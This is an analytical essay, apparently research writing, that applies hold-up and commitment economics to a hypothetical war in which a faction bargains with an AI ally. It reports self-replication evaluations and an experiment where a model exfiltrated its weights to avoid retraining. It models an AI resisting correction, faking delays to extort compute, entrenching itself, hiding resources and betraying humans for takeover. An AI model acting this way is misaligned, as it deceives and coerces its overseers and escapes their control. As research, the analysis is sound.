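An AI ally that could copy itself onto other machines might not need North to hand over the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked the skills this would require, such as buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tests of these skills. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

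UK AISI nevertheless considered models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simplified, and the evaluations test each skill separately, whereas a real system would have to use the skills in sequence without anyone noticing. When it introduced the evaluations, UK AISI said that a model that fails them probably can't replicate itself, but passing them doesn't show that a model can. The institute also found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being prompted.

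The details are less reassuring for North. The models did best at getting money and compute, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. If a faction gives its AI ally a copy of the weights already running on outside hardware, it has done the difficult part for the ally.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% over a similar period. In a separate test, a small open-weight model made a chain of three working copies of itself, on machines in three countries, in under three hours. The researchers conclude that there is "no single off switch" for an agent that leaves its original machines and keeps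 replicating.

These results are stronger than UK AISI's, but there are good reasons not to apply them directly to North's AI ally:

- The researchers built the target machines to be easy to break into and left out the defences a real company would have.
- They told the models which machine to target, and that machine already had suitable chips.
- The Claude and GPT models were copying a smaller, open-weight model, since they had no access to their own weights.

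Air and colleagues cite evidence that an AI system might try to take its own weights. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus did so in 35–80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. The experimenters had set up the situation, and nothing left their control. But an expected loss triggered the behavior, and an AI ally that expects to lose its compute, autonomy and access is in a similar position.

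### Does an old copy stop mattering?

The most hopeful argument for North is that it doesn't have to recall a copy and can simply wait for it to become outdated. The copy's abilities stay the same while newer models overtake it, and North can use those models to guard its networks against the copy. The jump from 6% to 81% in nine months shows how fast this can happen. Mistral replaced its own flagship in less than 11 months.

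But the AI ally can use the same time to improve. UK AISI found that the software around a model, which lets it use tools and break up tasks, can matter as much as the model. On a software engineering test, the best agents built on one generation of models historically matched or beat the next generation with only basic software. The gain from better software was largest in late 2024 and has shrunk since, so an old copy may benefit less from it now. Further training can also help. UK AISI found that small open-source models trained specifically for persuasion could rival larger, more expensive ones. But that was one skill, and a copy on 16 rented chips would have too little computing power for the training that produces a leading model.

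A simpler way for the AI ally to keep up is to replace its own weights with a newer open-weight model and pass on its notes, money and plans. UK AISI put the lag between open and closed models at four to eight months. An AI ally that always moved to the best open model would stay about that far behind the leading closed ones, however old its original weights were, but it would need money and compute to do so. Whether the copy becomes outdated, as North hopes, therefore depends on whether North has managed to withdraw both, and the table ranks money and rented compute among the harder grants to recover.

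The copy is most up to date just after the victory, when North is exhausted and still running its logistics on the AI ally's software, so the fact that it will be outdated in three years does not protect North in the first three months. The copy also becomes outdated only while somebody keeps building better models that North can use and trust, so a long halt in AI development would slow the process.

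An AI ally that moves to a newer model cannot be sure that the new model will share its goals, just as North cannot be sure that the AI ally shares North's. A cautious AI ally might therefore keep its old weights and fall behind, which would help North.

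## Who has the upper hand when the terms are reopened after victory?

A victor that can withdraw a grant may prefer to continue it on worse terms for the ally. North's minister could leave the AI ally's machines running but announce that it will now get half the compute for the same work. The AI ally would then have to choose between half and nothing. It might also be able to threaten North, because North's convoys depend on it. Economists have studied situations like this since the 1970s, mostly between companies. Their theory covers who gains when terms are reopened and how each side behaves beforehand if it expects this.

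### How hold-up works

Hold-up means reopening the terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use the press. The owner breaks even, because he spends $1,500 a day running it and $4,000 a day paying off its cost. Once the press is installed, the only other publisher in reach would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher can then claim that business is bad and offer slightly more than $3,500, which the owner will accept because he has no better option. He loses almost $2,000 a day. If there were no other publisher, he could lose up to $3,000 a day, since the press would earn only $1,000 a day after running costs if he moved it elsewhere.

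The owner was in a strong position until he installed the press. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes how a contest among many bidders turns into a relationship between very few, because some assets lose much of their value when moved to another use or customer. In a UBS article, the economist Oliver Hart gives the example of a coal mine. Many power companies could build a plant next to it, but once one of them has, the mine and that plant have to deal with each other.

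Skills often become specific to one customer on the job, too. At the start of the war, the AI ally might have had offers from North, South and several neutral companies. By the end, it has spent two years learning how North's depots record their stock and which commanders exaggerate their needs. Hardly anybody else would pay for that knowledge, so the AI ally might still do better by staying even if North cut the AI's compute.

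People who expect a partner to reopen the terms protect themselves. Klein and colleagues predict that they will invest less in assets that are useful with only one partner, and that a publisher might pay for standby presses it would otherwise not need. They point out that newspapers generally own their presses because they can't wait for another one, while book publishers, who can wait, generally don't. According to Williamson, researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of his theory by 2006, and the results broadly supported it. Those tests are about firms, so they support the reasoning but don't show that it holds for an AI system.

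Hold-up is also less common than the theory might suggest. Williamson thinks most people do what they promise most of the time, without calculating whether doing so benefits them. Problems arise when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high, as is usually the case at the end of a war.

### Who decides what the bargain does not cover

North and its AI ally could try to prevent hold-up by writing a contract that covers every situation. Economists doubt that anyone can do this for a complicated agreement, so they ask who decides in situations the contract doesn't cover. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart answer that the owner of each asset holds the residual control rights, meaning the power to make any decision about the asset's use that the owner hasn't signed away.

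In one example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so whoever owns the press decides. The second run will probably go ahead, because both sides can gain from it. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, and so gets more of the profit than one who doesn't.

Suppose North has promised its AI ally 3,200 chips to run military logistics until the war ends. North wins, and now it needs food deliveries to bombed cities, which the agreement didn't mention. North has residual control over the machines, so it can refuse to run anything on them except food deliveries. If the AI ally has residual control over the dispatch software in practice, it can refuse to plan those deliveries until it gets more chips.

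*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. In its example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to the only customer, a tycoon. Whether he does depends on how many people can block him afterwards. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree before he can earn anything. With a three-way split he expects 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the tycoon, because the skipper is easy to replace. He then expects 120 and learns the cuisine.

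An owner might promise to use its residual rights only when both sides gain. Williamson argues that such promises don't enforce themselves, partly because the owner keeps the accounts and can misreport what happened. Grossman and Hart add that nobody can write such a promise in enforceable detail, because residual rights are the powers that the parties couldn't specify in advance. If North promised to cut the AI ally's compute only in an emergency, North would also decide what counts as an emergency.

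### Why a wartime bargain with an AI leaves so much open

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training, with a contract for a human worker. Both are attempts to set out in advance what another party should do, and both leave something out. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, for example, the system learned to circle the targets instead of finishing the race. They conclude that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

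Some gaps in human contracts exist because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, or certain facts are impossible to prove to a judge. Others are deliberate. The parties may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or one of them may have noticed a gap and kept quiet because mentioning it would give away useful information.

A wartime bargain would probably suffer from all of these problems. North's negotiators are in a hurry, and they can't describe the peace because they don't know where the border will be. Nobody could easily prove afterwards whether the AI ally had planned the convoys as well as it could. The AI ally might also notice that the terms don't mention accounts it creates for its own copies, and say nothing.

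Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill many of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it because she knows she would lose money or her reputation by breaking it. A robot whose reward function has the same terms knocks the vase over. The worker can also expect a neutral process to settle any dispute. Williamson argues that companies rarely use courts, but that courts still limit what each side can threaten.

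North and its AI ally have no neutral court, since North's judges work for North, and there is no custom about what a victorious state owes an AI system. The ally's goals came from an earlier incomplete contract, the reward function its developers used in training, so North may not know what those goals are when it bargains.

This goes further than Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. They wrote about developers who set an AI system's rewards, and noted that developer and system don't bargain over those rewards as people bargain over contract terms. They also discuss advanced systems that might resist changes to their goals, but call their conclusions about such systems speculative.

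### How much effort the AI ally would put in

A numerical example illustrates the loss from hold-up. Suppose the AI ally spends *i* units of machine time fitting itself to North's systems, time it could have spent on its own goals. After the victory, the fitted system produces a surplus of 12√*i* for the two to share, so each extra unit of machine time adds less than the one before.

The numbers are invented, but the method is Grossman and Hart's. The two sides can't agree on the amount of effort in advance, so they bargain after the AI ally has made the effort. Each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

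An extra unit of effort adds 6/√*i* to the surplus and costs 1, so the two together gain from more effort until *i* reaches 36. The surplus is then 72, and subtracting the effort leaves a net gain of 36.

Now suppose North controls everything, so that neither side gets anything without a deal. They split the surplus equally, and the AI ally receives 6√*i*. An extra unit of effort is worth only 3/√*i* to it, so it stops at 9 units. The surplus is 36 and each side gets 18. After subtracting its effort, the AI ally gains 9, which makes the joint gain 27. That is 9 less than the most they could have gained together, and nobody receives the difference.

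North wouldn't do better by taking more than half of the surplus. If the AI ally expects a share *s*, it puts in effort of 36*s*² and North keeps 72*s*(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is one half. If the ally expected North to take everything, it would put in no effort and North would get nothing. Hart and Moore's yacht example suggests another danger. If the machines belong to a landlord who also has to agree, and the three split the surplus equally, the ally's effort falls to 4 and North gets 8.

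Next, suppose North grants the AI ally the copy of its weights on outside hardware. Some of what it learned, such as how to supply cities over a damaged rail network, is now worth 4√*i* to other customers. The AI ally can get that much without North, and a deal with North adds another 8√*i*. The AI ally gets half of the addition, for a total of 8√*i*, so it puts in an effort of 16. The surplus is 48, of which the AI ally gets 32 and North gets 16. After the effort is subtracted, the AI ally gains 16 and the two together gain 32.

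The copy raises the total gain from 27 to 32, but North's own gain falls from 18 to 16. A stronger fallback for the AI ally continues the pattern:

| What the AI ally can get without North | Effort | Surplus | AI ally's net gain | North's gain | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 36 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 4√*i* | 16 | 48 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 8√*i* | 25 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| 12√*i* | 36 | 72 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

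North may therefore refuse a grant that would make the two sides better off in total, unless the AI ally compensates it in advance. For the copy, that payment has to be more than the 2 units North loses and less than the 7 the AI ally gains. If North had planned to pay the AI ally 5 units of money at the start, it could instead hand over the copy along with 1 unit. North would then be 2 units better off than without the grant, and the AI ally 3 units better off.

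In the bottom row, the victor has given up all its bargaining power. This matches a standard result that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise as selling the firm to the agent. An agent that collects the whole return will choose the best level of effort, and it pays the original owner a price at the start. Here the price would have to be between 18 and 27. The arrangement works only if the agent can afford that price, and an AI ally that owns nothing before the war can pay only by accepting less for its work.

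These figures also leave out the danger of the copy, which North can't recall. If North counts that danger as a loss of more than 5 units, the grant lowers the total as well, and North is right to refuse it. If the AI ally gets its share only after a victory, and the chance of victory is 80%, its effort with North in full control falls from 9 to 5.76.

### When the AI ally holds up the victor

North's power in the model rests on its control of everything the AI ally needs. But Klein and colleagues think their example may be more realistic with the roles reversed, so that the press owner squeezes the publisher. The owner can invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove. He can also threaten to remove the press. Removing it would be illegal and a court might forbid it, but the threat is credible because even a short interruption hurts a newspaper.

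An AI ally that runs North's supply lines could do the same. It could report that routes need replanning and slow the convoys until North restores the AI's compute. North would struggle to tell a real delay from an invented one, and couldn't leave a city hungry while it investigated.

Owning the trucks, depots and data centres would not solve this. Grossman and Hart assume that choosing how to use an asset takes no special skill, so an owner can always find somebody to carry out its wishes. But after the AI ally has made the logistics decisions for two years, North may have nobody else who can make them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is the ability to get one's way in practice. North has formal authority to reroute a convoy, but the AI ally may be the only one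 that knows which bridges can carry it.

Aghion and Tirole's model also gives North a reason to get into this position. An agent puts more work into learning about its task if it doesn't expect its principal to overrule it, and a principal who knows little is less likely to do so. North could therefore get better logistics during the war by not learning how they work, but its ignorance would put it at a disadvantage afterwards.

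The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the AI ally gains from being able to harm North by leaving. Suppose it has no copy and no other customers, but could make North lose 4√*i* by walking out. An agreement now produces the surplus of 12√*i* and avoids that loss, so it is worth 16√*i*. Half of that is 8√*i*, exactly what the AI ally received when it had a copy and other customers. It again puts in 16, and North again gets 16. A victor that refused to grant the copy but granted authority over its logistics could end up with the same bargain.

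But the effort might not be useful. Klein and colleagues expect people to spend real resources to improve their position for the next negotiation. Suppose the AI ally, on top of its useful work, can spend *j* units on making itself harder to do without, for instance by leaving its methods undocumented, and that North's potential loss is then 4√*j*. The AI ally gains half of that loss in the bargaining, so it spends 1 unit and gains 2. North ends up with 16 again, but the total gain is only 26, less than it would be without this effort.

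Hold-up by North isn't always harmful. Hart and Moore note that when people would otherwise invest too much, the threat of hold-up can bring their investment closer to the right level. Some fear of losing its grants might discourage the AI ally from entrenching itself, but it might equally lead it to do so faster. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, because that depends on what the AI ally can do without North noticing.

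Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect a similar problem with advanced AI systems in general. If people discover that they gave a system the wrong goal, they may have to give it something in return for accepting a new one. The original terms determine how much the system can demand, and a system that foresees the renegotiation has a reason to increase that amount beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest designing the original terms with this renegotiation in mind.

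The AI ally can also reopen the terms before victory. If it left on the eve of a decisive battle, North would lose the 30 units that its help is worth, or more if North's human planners have moved to other jobs. Under an equal split, the AI ally could demand at least 15 more units for staying. Its bargaining position weakens once the fighting stops and improves again if peacetime services come to rely on it. How fast North can replace it, and at what cost, then matters more than who won the war.

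### Does the theory still apply when one side is an AI?

An AI system can't own property or sue, but the theory may still apply because Grossman and Hart define ownership as control. They quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought an owner's rights were substantially the same as those that come with possession. An AI ally that runs on machines North can't reach has a fallback whether or not a court would call those machines its property.

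But control without legal title is harder to see, and somebody else can take it by force. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides know who controls what and each other's payoffs. North might not know what its ally controls, just as OpenAI did not know about its agents' stolen credentials. Suppose the AI ally secretly has outside machines and puts in 16, so the surplus is 48. North thinks its ally has no alternative and offers 24, while the ally expects 32. In the model the two always reach a deal, but here each might think the other is bluffing, and the negotiations could fail.

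In Grossman and Hart's theory, when one party buys the residual rights over an asset, the other loses them. But if North gives the AI ally a copy of its weights, North still has the original and can run it as before. However, North loses the power to exclude, which is the only power an owner has in Hart and Moore's version. The theory therefore still describes what North gives up.

Hart and Moore also assume that an employer can't own a worker's skills, since slavery is illegal. An AI ally's skills are partly stored in files. If North holds the files, it could retrain a copy of its ally to do the same work with more convenient goals, then stop bargaining with the original. An ally that expected this would expect no share of the surplus, and in the model would put in no effort. The ally could also keep what it learned in notes that North can't read. Hold-up by North is therefore a more serious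 threat to an AI ally than to a human worker, provided that retraining changes the goals and keeps the skills. If the copy kept its old goals, North would have to strike the same bargain with it.

Economists have also criticized the theory. According to VoxEU, Hart later dropped residual control rights from nearly all of his work because of an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They argued, roughly, that parties who can work out what each outcome would be worth to them don't have to describe the outcomes in advance. They can agree on a procedure in which each reports afterwards what happened, with penalties that make it in their interest to be honest. Grossman and Hart had raised a similar worry in a footnote, and answered that there are too many possible situations, each needing different actions, for a contract to cover them all cheaply.

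This objection seems weaker for North than for two companies, because somebody would have to collect the penalties, and North and its AI ally have no arbiter whom both would obey. Williamson notes that an arbiter, as well as the two parties, has to know the truth.

The most serious doubt about the model concerns the AI ally's preferences. The model assumes that the ally puts in more effort when it expects a larger share, but the experiment that offered Claude 3 Opus money gave that assumption little support. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue, however, that strategic behaviour doesn't require humanlike wants. If an AI system's reward differs from what people value, the system and those people are already in a game where each can do well by its own measure at the other's expense.

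That explains why an AI ally might act against North's interests, but not whether it would work less because it expects a bad deal in two years. If it would work just as hard, North could promise nothing, keep every asset and still receive the full effort of 36, leaving it with the whole surplus of 72. Before the war, North would have to guess which sort of system it has, and if it guessed wrong, it would lose most of the help it was counting on.

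## Why would an AI ally ask for concessions that cannot be undone?

If the AI ally's effort depends on its reward, it will want to know before the war whether North will actually deliver that reward. Asking North doesn't help much, since a faction that fears defeat will promise almost anything. The AI ally does better to work out what North will want the day after victory, when North has already received the help but still owes the reward.

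### Why a sincere promise can fail

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government's best plan can stop being its best plan once people have acted on it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. One of their examples is patents. To encourage invention, a government promises inventors that nobody else may copy their work for some years. But once an invention exists, the country would be better off if everyone could copy it at once. Even if the government meant its promise and its aims haven't changed, it now does better by breaking its word. Inventors who foresee this have less reason to invent.

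North's promise has the same weakness. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that a promise, unlike a threat, burdens its maker when it works rather than when it fails. If North promises its AI ally 20 units for a victory and the ally delivers, North owes 20 units for help it no longer needs.

The AI ally can work backwards from North's last decision, which is whether to keep its promise after winning the war. Keeping it would lower North's payoff by 20 and bring nothing new, so a North that looked only at its own payoff would break the promise, at least if the ally couldn't hurt it by leaving. The AI ally can foresee this before the war and treat the promise as worthless. Even a North that fully intends to keep its promise has this problem, because the ally can't tell that promise from a dishonest one. The ministers who make the promise may also be out of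 office by the time it falls due.

The usual remedy is to give up the choice in advance. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling quotes his own summary of the work that made this idea famous: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He notes that ancient enemies exchanged hostages and married their sons and daughters to each other.

Instead of a payment, North could give its AI ally a hostage, such as an archive of state secrets that the ally would publish if North didn't pay. If publication would hurt North by more than 20, North would do better to pay the 20 on the day after victory. But the ally could use the same archive to demand another 20, and then another.

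In the course notes *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins writes that a commitment works only if the other side sees it and the person making it cannot reverse it. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, a driver can win by removing the steering wheel, as long as the other driver notices.

An AI ally would ask for an irreversible concession because its value to the ally does not depend on what North wants later. A concession is irreversible here if North could not undo it by any means it would be willing to use. The clearest example among North's grants is the copy of the weights on outside hardware.

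### The price of distrust

Suppose that helping North uses 6 units of the AI ally's machine time, whether or not North wins. North has an 80% chance of winning and promises the ally 20 units if it does, so the promise would be worth 16 units on average if North were certain to keep it. If the ally thinks North will keep its promise with probability *q*, the promise is worth 16*q* units. That makes up for the 6 units only if *q* is at least 0.375.

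An AI ally that puts the probability at 0.2 values the promise at 3.2, so it needs another 2.8 in concessions that North can't take back. If it expects nothing from the promise, it needs all 6 in such concessions.

| AI ally's belief that North will pay | Value of the promise to the AI ally | Advance it needs | North's gain if it pays the 20 | North's gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 30 |
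| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 27.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 24 |

The last two columns compare North's position with fighting alone. The AI ally's help is worth 30 to North, as before, and keeping the promise reduces North's payoff by 16 on average. North therefore gains 16 more by breaking its word, whatever the AI ally believes, and the AI ally can work this out too.

North could try to make up for the distrust by promising more. Redwood Research thinks this can work up to a point, but that an implausibly high offer may make an AI suspicious. At a belief of 0.2, a promise of 37.5 would be enough without any advance, but an honest North would then give up 30 on average, which is everything it gains from the alliance. At a belief of 0.05, the promise would have to be 150, which is more than victory is worth, so the AI ally would be right to doubt it.

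An honest North that nobody believes therefore does best to drop the promise and hand over 6 units up front, which leaves it with a gain of 24. It would do no better if the AI ally trusted it completely, because it would then have to promise 7.5 units on victory, which also averages 6 units. But North can't get the advance back if it loses the war.

That calculation treats the advance as a fixed loss, which may be badly wrong for a copy of the weights. Suppose the copy adds an 8% chance that it later helps to ruin the country, a loss of 300, or three times the value of victory. The expected loss is 24, which wipes out North's gain. At 3%, North would still be 15 units ahead. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within five percentage points, so North could easily accept a bargain that leaves it worse off than fighting alone.

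Some irreversible concessions are not dangerous in this way. North could give the AI ally machine time for its own calculations during the war, or donate to a cause it favours. North can't take back either one, but neither puts a copy of the AI ally beyond North's reach. The taxonomy of barriers to trade favours concessions of this kind. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a discussion document, similarly proposes that an AI that admits to being misaligned should get compute in a secure environment or money for a cause, but never free control of resources it could use to seize power.

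But these payments suit an AI system with short-term goals. A system with plans for the next century will want something that lasts, and North has more reason to fear that kind of system.

### Paying before victory without paying before the help

A second problem with an advance is that the AI ally may keep it and not help. An ally that believes North with probability 0.2 and has just received its 2.8 units would now give up 6 units by helping and gain 3.2. It does better to keep the 2.8 and do nothing, so the advance has moved the problem of trust from the ally to North.

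North can reduce this problem by granting concessions before victory, but only as the help arrives. If the war lasts 24 months, it could grant a quarter of a unit each month in return for work that leaves the AI ally a quarter of a unit worse off. Neither side then risks losing more than a month's work or a month's concessions. Machine time is easy to hand over in instalments, but a copy of the weights isn't, because part of the file is useless and North has nothing left to withhold once the AI ally has the whole file.

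The AI ally's alternatives also matter. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* gives a formula for when a misaligned AI would cooperate with humans instead of helping other AIs take over. The formula compares two products. The first is the value of the AI's compensation times the chance that humans win even if it works against them. The second is how much more an AI takeover would be worth to it than the compensation, times how much its betrayal would lower the humans' chances. The AI cooperates if the first is larger.

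Suppose an AI values the compensation at 20 and a takeover at 100. Humans have a 90% chance of winning if it cooperates and an 80% chance if it betrays them. Cooperation gains the AI the compensation in the 80% of cases where humans win either way, which scores 16. Betrayal gains it a takeover in place of the compensation in the 10% of cases where its choice decides the outcome, which scores 8, so the AI cooperates. If it gives the promise only a 50% chance of being kept, the compensation counts as 10. Cooperation then scores 8 and betrayal 9. A belief of 0.5 was more than enough in North's simple bargain, but it is too low for an AI with betrayal as an alternative.

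The document acknowledges that once humans have "won", they may not want to spend resources on the misaligned AIs that helped them. One reason it gives for hope is that advanced AI should make people so rich that generous compensation would cost them almost nothing. That reason doesn't apply to a faction that has just won an ordinary war. North would have cities to rebuild and might want to spend the 20 units on housing instead.

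### Trustees and other go-betweens

Several proposals, including Redwood Research's foundation, put a third party between the humans and the AI system. The AI would have to trust the foundation's trustees instead of the developer, and would decide with them how to spend its money, for instance on computing time to think about its own goals. Because the law may not force trustees to serve an AI's interests, Redwood Research wants developers to choose people who care about the job. Years later, a kind of truth commission, helped by far more capable AI systems, could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This would require someone to preserve the AI's weights and the records of what it did.

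War would put this arrangement at risk. If the foundation is in North, the government can seize its assets by emergency decree, and the trustees may face charges of helping a hostile system. The foundation's records could also be destroyed. A foundation abroad is safer, but only if North has already sent the money, in which case North has made an irreversible concession with a built-in delay.

Delaying payment is still useful. Suppose a neutral bank holds 8.3 units, which it will release to the foundation if North wins and return to North otherwise. If the AI ally thinks the bank is 90% likely to do as agreed, the deposit is worth 6 units to the ally, enough to cover its costs. The deposit costs North about 6.7 units on average, slightly more than the advance of 6, but North doesn't have to let a copy of the weights out. The difficulty is finding a bank that both sides trust and that the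 winner can't intimidate.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) proposes that an AI company sign separate contracts with people the AI has named as trustworthy. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company, and in return the company owes that person a sum if the AI behaves well. Each person then promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. The AI has to trust the person to keep this promise, because the law won't enforce it. It doesn't have to trust the company, because the person can sue if the company doesn't pay.

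Nardo admits that this fails if a seizure of power destroys the legal system, which could well happen in a civil war. Even if North's courts survive, its government could change contract law, which an AI company can't do, and many states let people sue them only on terms the states set. Nardo suggests choosing people from several countries, which would protect them from arrest but wouldn't give them access to North's treasury.

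One reader discussing the proposal suggested putting the money in escrow, so that the people who judge whether the AI has earned it never hold it. The payer would then have to put up the money immediately. Another reader objected that it can't be good for humanity if a large group of prominent people feel obliged to a non-human entity, and suspected that no major government would accept the idea. A government that expected to lose a war might be more willing to accept it. But the objection applies strongly to North, because the people who made its promise believable would also lobby for the AI ally after the war.

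In the same discussion, Nardo concluded that the credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises and little from the legal mechanism. If so, North's best asset might be a general or minister known for keeping promises, and the AI ally would have to worry about that person losing office.

Redwood Research compares an early AI that considers helping a later one against humans to somebody in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the conquering army will reward them. It calls the comparison potentially dubious. The historical record for such traitors is mixed. Redwood Research thinks humans might be better placed than the city to buy loyalty, because they would have to pay only one or a few AIs, while a city might have too many potential traitors to pay them all.

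### Letting the AI ally sign its own contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Under current law, a company owns its AI systems and has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The first system can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. Threatening to punish it does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

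A right not to be switched off wouldn't solve this either. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans can't credibly promise to keep honouring such a right as AIs become more capable, and that it benefits one side only at the other's expense. In a contract, by contrast, each side gives up something it values less than what it gets. If both expect to keep trading, they can gain much more in total from many small contracts than from destroying the other side now.

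They don't think a contract could stop the two sides from destroying each other. Such a contract would be too large for courts to enforce, and after a breach there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue".

North's bargain includes both a small agreement and a large one. A month of route planning in return for a month of compute is an ordinary contract, and a court could probably settle a dispute about it, especially if the other party were a private company. The 20 units promised on victory would be owed by a government that had just won a war and controlled the judges' salaries. A brave judge might order North to pay, but North could refuse.

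Governments obey their own laws partly because clerks and soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders. AI systems that carried out any order would weaken that protection. *Law-Following AI 3*, a forum post, warns that AI agents willing to break the law would make it harder for people to commit credibly now to what they will do once very capable AI exists.

The legal rights would have to exist before the war for the AI ally to have any confidence in them, and Nardo doubts that AIs will get legal personhood within five to ten years. Nardo also thinks AIs might not expect human courts to side with them against humans "when push comes to shove".

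### A record of honesty

North could also try to become known for telling AIs the truth. In *Being honest with AIs*, Redwood Research suggests three policies for AI companies:

- Never deceive an AI system about deals, and don't run tests that imitate a deal.
- Choose a particular phrase, announce it publicly, and never lie to an AI system when the phrase is present. The company would block outsiders from using it.
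- Compensate AI systems that suffer by their own standards because they helped, particularly if somebody deceived them.

Companies would announce these policies, and people would discuss them online. Future AIs would read the discussions in training and might conclude that nobody could have faked so many of them. The third policy has an upper limit, since a company can't give away most of the world's future resources. Redwood Research doesn't expect deals to help much against an AI with a very good chance of taking over.

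People's record of keeping promises to AIs is mixed so far. Greenblatt and Fish did pay the $4,000 they had offered Claude 3 Opus, although the original instructions also contained false statements about how its developer would train it. Redwood Research thinks future experiments should come with a disclaimer. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of the superintelligence-risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, reports that ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers when users promised it $2,000, and that some users treated this as a harmless trick. The page objects to making such promises and not paying.

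A war would make a policy of honesty harder to keep. Armies constantly deceive each other, and North would have good reason to feed false information to any AI system that South used. The special phrase would become a military secret, because South could steal it and use it to lie to North's ally. North also could not stop outsiders from using the phrase with a copy of the weights running on someone else's machines.

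Redwood Research considers it reasonable for developers to undermine the credibility of offers from criminals or foreign adversaries. If North's AI ally came from a developer that regarded North as an adversary, the developer might have trained the system to disbelieve the kind of offer North wants to make.

### What can the AI ally check?

All of these proposals assume that the AI ally can find out whether the contract, the trustees or the bank account exists. One reader of Nardo's proposal pointed out that a company could fake the AI's whole environment, including the contract. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem and had no clever solution.

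How easily humans can deceive an AI depends on how much contact it has with the world. If it sees only text that its developers have filtered, they can tell it almost anything. Faking a video call is harder than faking an email, and fooling an AI that moves freely around the internet, perhaps with a body in the physical world, is harder still. But an AI with that much contact is harder for humans to monitor.

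The taxonomy of barriers to trade is more optimistic. It argues that an AI system should ignore the possibility that its whole world is fake, because its decisions would not matter in that case. The system then only has to judge whether this particular deal is fake. An AI system that does AI research inside a company should know a lot about how people deceive AIs, so it could judge whether faking the evidence would cost more than honouring the deal.

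North's AI ally might be better able than most to tell whether what it sees is real. It spends the war exchanging messages with depots, railways and suppliers, and faking a consistent war for two years would take a huge amount of work, so it can be fairly sure that the war is real. It can be less sure about a bank account in a neutral country, which it may see only as a number on a screen.

An AI ally may also be unable to verify an irreversible concession. North could say it has put a copy of the weights on outside hardware, then write the messages that seem to come from that copy. An AI ally that thinks there is a 50% chance that its advance is fake needs an advance twice as large, 12 units instead of 6. It might also insist on choosing the hardware, which would make the copy easier to check but more dangerous for North.

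Even if the AI ally read the minutes of every cabinet meeting and learned that all the ministers intended to grant what they had promised, the ministers could still change their minds after the victory.

### Would the AI ally keep its side?

North has a matching worry, and *If Anyone Builds It* takes the strongest position on it, arguing that humans shouldn't make deals with a young AI that may become superintelligent, because it wouldn't keep them. Evolution gave people a sense of honour, so they sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them, but there is little reason to expect training to give an AI the same sense. Once nobody can punish the AI, it has no practical reason to keep its word either.

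The AI may sincerely say that it has committed itself and still be wrong about what it will want when it is more capable, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four.

Humans who can't tell whether an AI will keep its promise are like customers who can't tell whether a car works. If a working car is worth $10,000, a broken one nothing, and the price is $8,000, buying makes sense only if at least 80% of the cars work. Similarly, if North gives up 6 units in advance for help worth 30, it needs only a 20% chance that the AI ally will deliver. The AI ally had to see at least a 37.5% chance that North would keep its promise before relying on it, so it makes more sense for North to go first.

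But if the copy adds a 3% chance of losing 300 units, North is risking 15 units in total and needs at least a 50% chance that the AI ally will deliver. If the added chance is 8%, North is risking 30 units and has to be certain that the ally will deliver.

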